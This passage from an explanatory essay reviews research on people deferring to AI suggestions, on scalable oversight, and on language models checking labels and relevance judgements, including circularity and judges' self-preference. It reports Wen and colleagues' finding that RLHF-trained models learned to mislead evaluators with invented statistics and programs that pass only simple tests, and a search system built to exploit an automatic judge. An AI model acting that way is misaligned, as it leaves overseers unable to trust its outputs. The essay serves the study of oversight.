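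About 1,200 participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

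Hiring only sceptics would be premature. Four of the seven suggestions used for scoring were wrong, which favours people who reject a lot, and a useful checking model would be wrong far less often. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 35% of right ones, while a more trusting person rejects 65% and 25%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 71% of the time and the trusting person 69%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right 66% of the time and the trusting person 74%.

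People can also be too suspicious of suggestions they don't understand. One suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

### Looking for errors in published research

Experts can also find fewer errors with a model's help. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and suggest further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and others had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

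| Average per team | No AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's findings, such as a wrongly defined variable. Teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI, though both groups were about equally good at reproducing results. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Someone who looked only at how well the teams reproduced results would have concluded that ChatGPT did no harm.

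The teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors, but the experiment doesn't show that deferring to ChatGPT was the cause. They may have spent time writing prompts that they would otherwise have spent reading code. Teams that used ChatGPT more also tended to find more errors than those that used it less, the opposite of what we would expect if over-reliance were the cause, although there were too few teams to be sure. The number of errors found also varied widely between teams. Of the errors the organisers already knew about, teams with ChatGPT missed only about 4 percentage points more than teams without AI, and this difference could be chance.

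The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and current models are much better at reading code. A team with a newer model might well find more errors overall than a team without one, but it could still find fewer of the errors the model misses. This experiment didn't measure those errors separately.

### How deference can look like oversight

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This was encouraging for research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise models more capable than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suggested a simpler explanation, that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

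Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the rest, which have four options each. Alone, the person gets about 55 right. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they get 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82 right. This is more than either gets alone, although the person never evaluated anything the model wrote.

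The advantage disappears as the model improves. If a better model gets 95 questions right, including all 40 that the person knows, the same strategy also gets 95 right, because the person accepts all five of the model's mistakes. A test with the first model would have looked like successful oversight, but it would have given no reason to expect the person could supervise the better one.

The evidence for this explanation comes from general knowledge questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they didn't consult it at all. If questioning the model exposed its mistakes, one might expect longer conversations to help. But people probably ask more about harder questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. The reanalysis therefore weakens the claim that people were overseeing the model but doesn't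 prove that they were deferring to it. On questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full, the researchers found no link between conversation length and accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to research.

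GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the research suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident still after doing their research. One participant chose GPT-4's wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed" it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

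The research was of some use, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But they were working in fields they didn't know, and when GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. An annotator with relevant expertise might do much better.

### A court case where assistance helped

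Assistance can make people both faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on lawsuits over unpaid debts. If the person being sued doesn't respond, the court can rule against them by default, but only if the paperwork from the company suing meets legal requirements. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen of these requirements.

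The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1 that judged whether each requirement was satisfied. It quoted the relevant passages from the case file, and the reviewer could open the page with the quotation highlighted. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

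The assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements studied. On average, the students were right about 88% of the time alone, the assistant about 93%, and the students with the assistant about 94%. A student who accepted every recommendation would therefore have gained more than four points. The extra point over the assistant alone could be chance, so deferring to the assistant could account for most of the improvement.

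The students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. Much of their gain with the assistant came from rejecting fewer sound cases. For the debtor's address, students found 12 of the 19 defects with the assistant and 13 without it. When checking whether the company had asked for more money than its original claim allowed, they found 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it.

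The assistant's advantage over unaided people is probably the main reason the result differs from that of Shi and colleagues. In their study, Sonnet was right only slightly more often than the committees, partly because they had chosen datasets that were difficult for models. If a model's suggestions always raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points where the model was right and lowered it by 16.1 points where it was wrong, the two effects would cancel out for a model that was right 69% of the time. With a model that was right 93% of the time, people's overall accuracy would rise by about 5.7 points, even though they still corrected far fewer of its mistakes. The real effects would differ from task to task, but the calculation shows that the same tendency to defer can lower accuracy with one model and raise it with another.

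The court assistant's answers were also easy to verify. A student who would otherwise have searched dozens of pages for a date of last payment could look at a highlighted quotation, whereas nobody can settle whether a chatbot's message is deceptive from a single quotation. The court assistant saved the least time on whether the file contained a record of the customer's agreement, which is usually in one place, and on who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. The researchers didn't test the assistant without quotations, so it isn't clear how much the quotations helped. A quotation also can't show that the assistant has overlooked a conflicting document elsewhere in the file.

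Both groups had 80 minutes of training and a checklist, so these can't explain the difference between the groups. But they may have helped the students who had the assistant notice its mistakes. The study lasted only four hours, and people who use such a tool every day may check it less carefully over time.

### What might reduce deference

One possible remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's. Shi and colleagues suggest this based on work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people think before accepting advice, but they didn't test it. Recchia's participants gave their own estimate first and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. All of them gave an estimate first, so the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred more if they hadn't.

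Having reviewers judge before they see the model's answer is more promising if the company keeps that first judgement. The model can't have influenced it, and a second reviewer can examine any disagreement. This would be expensive where people and models disagree as often as they did in the main study. There, either the committee or Sonnet, but not both, was right on 282 of 1,000 items, so at least that many would need a second reviewer. Judging first also loses much of the time that a model's help can save.

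A cheaper option is to hide the model's verdict on a random sample of items and compare reviewers' accuracy with and without it. This would measure deference in the company's own work, though it wouldn't prevent it. The sample would have to be large if the model is usually right. If the model is wrong on 10% of items, only about 100 items in a sample of 1,000 would show whether reviewers correct its mistakes.

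Another remedy is to show people evidence without the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues report that Rishub Jain and colleagues tried this in a fact-checking study, and that people relied on the model more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence than when they saw its conclusion. Of these remedies, this one has the most direct support, but that support comes from one kind of task, where evidence is relatively easy to find.

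Hiding the verdict may not be enough if the model still chooses what people see. In one factual item, three people had to identify a Danish film director from clues about his age. Gemini had the correct answer, but it showed them only smaller questions, some with answers filled in. Each started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director, so they would have done better to see Gemini's verdict and accept it.

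Companies could also plant known errors in the model's suggestions to keep reviewers alert, though the evidence that this works is weak. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions wrong for half their participants and right for the rest, and found no clear difference in how well the two groups checked the remaining seven. But they don't mention telling participants that the early suggestions were wrong, and many may not have noticed. Planting errors throughout the work and pointing out the ones people miss might have more effect.

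Planted errors are more clearly useful for finding out what reviewers miss. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of suggestions with a mistyped or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A company that planted only typing mistakes would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. The average research team, looking for errors in real papers, missed 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about.

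Assessing one reviewer takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to about 10 points either way, but each error takes time to prepare and review. A company can get useful results sooner by pooling data across reviewers, which would show what kinds of mistake get through even if the company can't yet tell who misses them.

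## When a model checks the labels that train models

Even reviewers who never defer to a checking model usually use it to choose which labels to re-examine, so it matters how the model learned to tell right labels from wrong ones. It usually learned partly from human labels, and it may belong to the same family as the model that the corrected labels will train. Critics call this circularity, a term that covers four different problems.

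The checker may have learned from the labels it now reviews. If developers adjust its prompt until its outputs match existing annotations, it will accept any consistent mistake in those annotations as correct. A checker tuned to the chest scan labels described earlier would have learned to count small lymph nodes as abnormal.

The checker may also make the same mistakes as the model being trained. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, so if ChatGPT wrote a bug because it misunderstood a library, CriticGPT might well miss the bug.

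People and the model checking their labels may also make the same mistake. Neither then flags the wrong label, and methods for finding wrong labels often treat a label as correct when it matches the model's answer.

Checked labels lean towards the checker's answers, and the next model learns from them. If that model is later used to check labels, it may approve the same mistakes.

A checker unrelated to the model in training could avoid that model's mistakes, but it wouldn't help with mistakes that nearly everyone makes, so the two kinds of mistakes need separate solutions.

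### What one round of checking does

Suppose people give 1,000 items one of two possible labels and get 100 wrong. The checker makes the same mistake on 40 of these and accepts them. It flags the other 60, and reviewers fix them all. It also flags 60 correct labels. Reviewers keep 45 of those but wrongly change the other 15.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 55 |
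| Wrong labels the checker accepts | 40 | 55 |
| Wrong labels the checker disputes | 60 | 0 |
| Correct labels the checker disputes | 60 | 45 |
| Checker's agreement with the labels | 88% | 95.5% |
| Score of a model that is always right | 90% | 94.5% |

The number of errors fell by almost half, so circularity alone isn't a reason to avoid using models to check labels. But the checker misses all 55 remaining errors, and the 45 labels it still flags are correct. Running the same checker again would produce 45 false alarms and find no errors.

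The checker's agreement with the labels rose to 95.5%, but it is still right on only 90% of the items, as before. Measured against the labels before the review, a model that was always right would have scored 90% and the checker 88%. After the review, the always-right model would score 94.5%, below the checker's 95.5%, because 55 of its correct answers don't match the labels. A developer who used this dataset to choose between the two models would pick the worse one.

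### The dispute over relevance judgements

Researchers who evaluate search systems have debated this problem in the most detail. They score systems using relevance judgements, which are labels that record whether each document is relevant to a query. The best-known source is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1991. Teams submit ranked search results, and assessors label the documents near the top. A typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024).

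A language model can judge relevance much more cheaply than human assessors can. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that the same model could also retrieve and rank the documents, so it might be evaluating its own output. In 2024, however, other researchers concluded that UMBRELA, which prompts a language model for the labels, could replace TREC's human assessors. They ranked 75 systems using UMBRELA's labels, and the result closely matched the ranking from human labels, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 5% of pairs were ordered differently.

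Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that much of this agreement came from the easy task of telling good systems from bad ones. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in roughly a quarter of pairs. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found that model judgements ranked the top systems unfairly and often indicated statistically significant differences where human judgements didn't.

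Clarke's team had also entered a system built to exploit automatic judging. It collected the top documents from 15 preliminary searches, used GPT-4o to judge them, and ranked them by those judgments. The system placed 5th when scored with UMBRELA's judgments and 28th when scored with the human assessors' judgments.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as the judge, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges. Across the top 60 systems, τ fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means UMBRELA and the human judges ranked seven of the ten pairs of systems in opposite order.

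The simulation is an extreme case, because it used the same labels to order the documents and to score them. The human judgements also covered only 27 queries, so the result for five systems is uncertain. But reordering the results with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems' scores under human judgement too. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to build a good judge into their systems, but that judge can then no longer evaluate those systems fairly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) therefore limits the objection, and treats model judges as valid for systems that don't use such judges.

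Soboroff objects more generally that no system can score higher than the answer key, so a key written by a model can't show that another system is better than that model. This limit affected the always-right model in the example above. Soboroff accepts that human answer keys have the same limit, but he prefers them because search systems are meant to serve people and because the model that writes the key is probably also part of the systems being tested.

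This argument is strong for benchmarks but weaker for training data, where labels can contain errors and still be useful. Soboroff allows that model judgements may be good enough for training. He also suggests having a model follow the assessor and check for mistakes, though he warns that people tend to trust computers too much.

### Whose judgement is right

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, measured how far model judges favour model-based search systems. They sorted 100 search results per query by the human labels to get the ideal order by the assessors' standard, then compared it with orders produced by language models. On the 2019 TREC data, the ideal order scored 0.892 under human judgements and the best model-based order scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ideal order scored 0.864 and the model-based one 0.947.

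Balog and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards model-based systems. However, a ranking built from human labels will score well against those same labels, which is the same circularity in reverse. The reversal shows that the judge's relevance ratings are closer to the other models' than to the assessors', but not whose ratings were correct.

In *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) had five models re-judge about 18,300 pairs of a query and a podcast segment. In 826 cases, the majority of the models and the original assessor chose opposite ends of the scale. Three search experts independently judged 22 of these cases and mostly sided with the models.

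This is good evidence that a single assessor can be badly wrong, and that a checking model can find such mistakes. But 22 pairs is a small sample, and all of them were extreme disagreements. The original assessors could listen to the recordings, and the paper doesn't mention whether the experts did. The experts also didn't review any labels that the models and the assessor agreed on.

Another approach keeps the human assessor as the standard and uses the model only to extend their work. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trains a small add-on for each topic, deliberately overfitting it to one assessor's judgements, then uses it to label documents the assessor never saw. This avoids relying on a general-purpose model's standard of relevance. But the add-on is unsuitable for correcting the assessor, because it would also learn the assessor's mistakes.

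Whether model judgements are good enough can also depend on the measure. On a Brazilian Portuguese dataset, *NormasTCU* (2026) found that a model rated documents too generously. The model's labels were still usable for comparing systems by how high they ranked relevant documents, but not by how many relevant documents they put in the top ten.

### Whether models favour their own work

A checker that favours text from its own model family would be a poor judge of that family's answers. Simple comparisons give inconsistent evidence of this bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten models gave their own answers with those they gave other models' answers. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 clearly scored their own higher, by 1.09, 0.86 and 0.51 points. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model clearly scored their own lower, and the other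 five showed no clear difference. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences.

A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. It may also be unable to solve the problem, in which case it may approve a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer to the same question from a similarly capable model. If the figures are 60% and 55%, only the 5-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

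Some self-preference seems real. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each model's ranking of its own medical answers with other judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge favoured its own, and two GPT models did so most. The apparent bias depends heavily on the measure used. One of the GPT models, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A judge that scored every answer harshly, but its own less harshly, would produce both figures.

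The preference can extend to related models. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) had eight models that rank search results judge one another. Each tended to give the highest scores to itself and to models from its own family. The high scores for itself were almost inevitable, because each model sorts documents by its own score and, as a judge, calls every document above some score relevant, so its own ranking puts all the "relevant" documents first. The preference for models from the same family is more informative. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites research in which judges favoured models that merely behaved like them.

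But model judges don't favour everything a model has written. Balog and colleagues had one Gemini model rewrite human-written passages and another judge their relevance. The second model didn't rate the rewritten versions higher.

The distinction between bias towards related models and shared errors matters less to a company checking annotations than to these researchers. If the checker and the model in training make the same mistake about a library, the checker will approve the wrong answer even without that bias, and hiding who wrote the answer wouldn't help.

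### How a checker's preferences reach the next model

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can favour a model it has never encountered. One model writes training data for a second, the student. A judge related to the first model may then give the student inflated scores, because the student has picked up habits that the judge rates highly. The paper measures this inflation against the scores of an unrelated judge of similar ability.

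A checker that only filters or corrects human labels should have a weaker influence, since people still produced most of the data. In the worked example, the checker changed 75 of 1,000 labels, 60 of them for the better. But the next model would learn from 55 errors that all match the checker's answers. If the company then evaluated that model with the same checker, the checker would count those errors as correct.

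In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns when people approve wrong answers, which is a related danger. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, it wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge them and could run tests.

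The researchers trained the question-answering model on two different rewards, one a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots and the other based on people's ratings of answers to this kind of question. For programs, they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The last two columns cover problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

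| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics or more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the kind of simple tests that evaluators write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

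The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The models were small by current standards, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words). Evaluators already accepted many wrong answers before training, so the models had many mistaken approvals to exploit. The experiment didn't include a checking model, but it does show why errors shared by people and checkers are dangerous. If a checker learned from the same approvals, it would probably accept many of the same bad arguments, and training would reward them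 twice.

### Four replies to the objection

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, which is an argument for using models to check labels. For example, a reader can find a false step in many mathematical proofs without being able to write them. Checking isn't easier when there are only two possible labels, because rejecting one is the same as choosing the other. Soboroff makes a similar point about search, where judging a document and retrieving it both require predicting whether it is relevant. Wen and colleagues found that training can also make checking harder.

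Another reply is that tests and planted errors provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Tests are the best answer available for code, but they have to be thorough. The programming problems in Wen's experiment had an average of 34 tests each, and a model trained on only the two simplest tests learned to write programs that looked right even when they were wrong.

Planted errors are more limited, because people can only plant mistakes they recognise. The 40 errors that people and the checker share in the worked example are the least likely to appear in such a test. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, like the bugs in CriticGPT's training data. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than chance on their own models' wrong programs.

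A company could also use a checker from another model family, which should reduce self-preference and some shared errors. If a second checker with 90% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would dispute about 50 of the 55 errors left in the example. If it shared half of those 55 errors, it would dispute only about 27.

The evidence suggests that models from different families are far from independent. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essay scoring, models agreed with one another more than with people in nearly every comparison. Meng and colleagues found that two older families of ranking models preferred each other's results to those of a newer family that reasons before it answers. In the study of human corrections described in the previous section, a model's mistakes overlapped more with another model's than with people's. A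 second family of models is therefore worth using, but it can't replace people.

The most useful response is a blind human audit, in which people label a random sample without seeing the original label or the checker's verdict. The sample must include labels that the checker accepted. In the example, an audit of only the disputed labels would find no errors, because all 45 are correct. A random sample of 200 from the 955 accepted labels would include about 12 wrong ones.

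However, the auditors might make the same mistakes as the original annotators. If they repeated all 40 shared errors, they would find only about three wrong labels in those 200 and estimate an error rate of 1.6% instead of 5.8%. Auditors need something the annotators lacked, such as more time, more expertise or better evidence.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has an unusually good source of such evidence in feedback from the people who made the searches. Balog and colleagues describe how Bing's researchers chose a prompt by comparing the model's labels with this feedback. The searchers knew what they were looking for, so their feedback could show whether the model or hired human judges did better, and the model did. Bing also regularly compares the model's labels with those of trained assessors.

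### The alternative annotator test

Developers without such evidence often justify a model by its agreement with annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rigorous way to do this. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well that annotator's label agrees with the others' labels, and how well the model's label does.
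2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator (call it M), and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model (A). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether M is significantly greater than A − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

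On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts.

The test suits its purpose of deciding whether a model can replace an annotator when no gold labels are available. It can also show that a model is better than individual annotators if the annotators make different mistakes. Suppose three people label 100 items and each gets a different 10 wrong. A model that is always right does better than the left-out person on that person's 10 errors and ties on the rest. M is 100% and A is 90%, so the model passes easily.

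If all three people get the same 10 items wrong, the model that is always right disagrees with everyone on those items, so M is 90% and A is 100%. With ε set at 10 percentage points, M isn't greater than A − ε, so the model fails. A model that copies all 10 mistakes ties on every item and passes.

The test therefore can't certify a checker whose job is to correct human labels. It uses the other annotators' labels as the standard, so it penalises the checker for finding a mistake they all made. Any score based on agreement with people has this weakness. Overall agreement with people can also obscure quirks in model judges, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which found that judges differed in what they preferred, such as longer answers or content that only one of the answers contained.

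Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of their test that compares the model with a single expert. That version would be better for assessing a checker, as long as the expert can recognise the annotators' common mistakes and also labels items on which the annotators and the checker agree.
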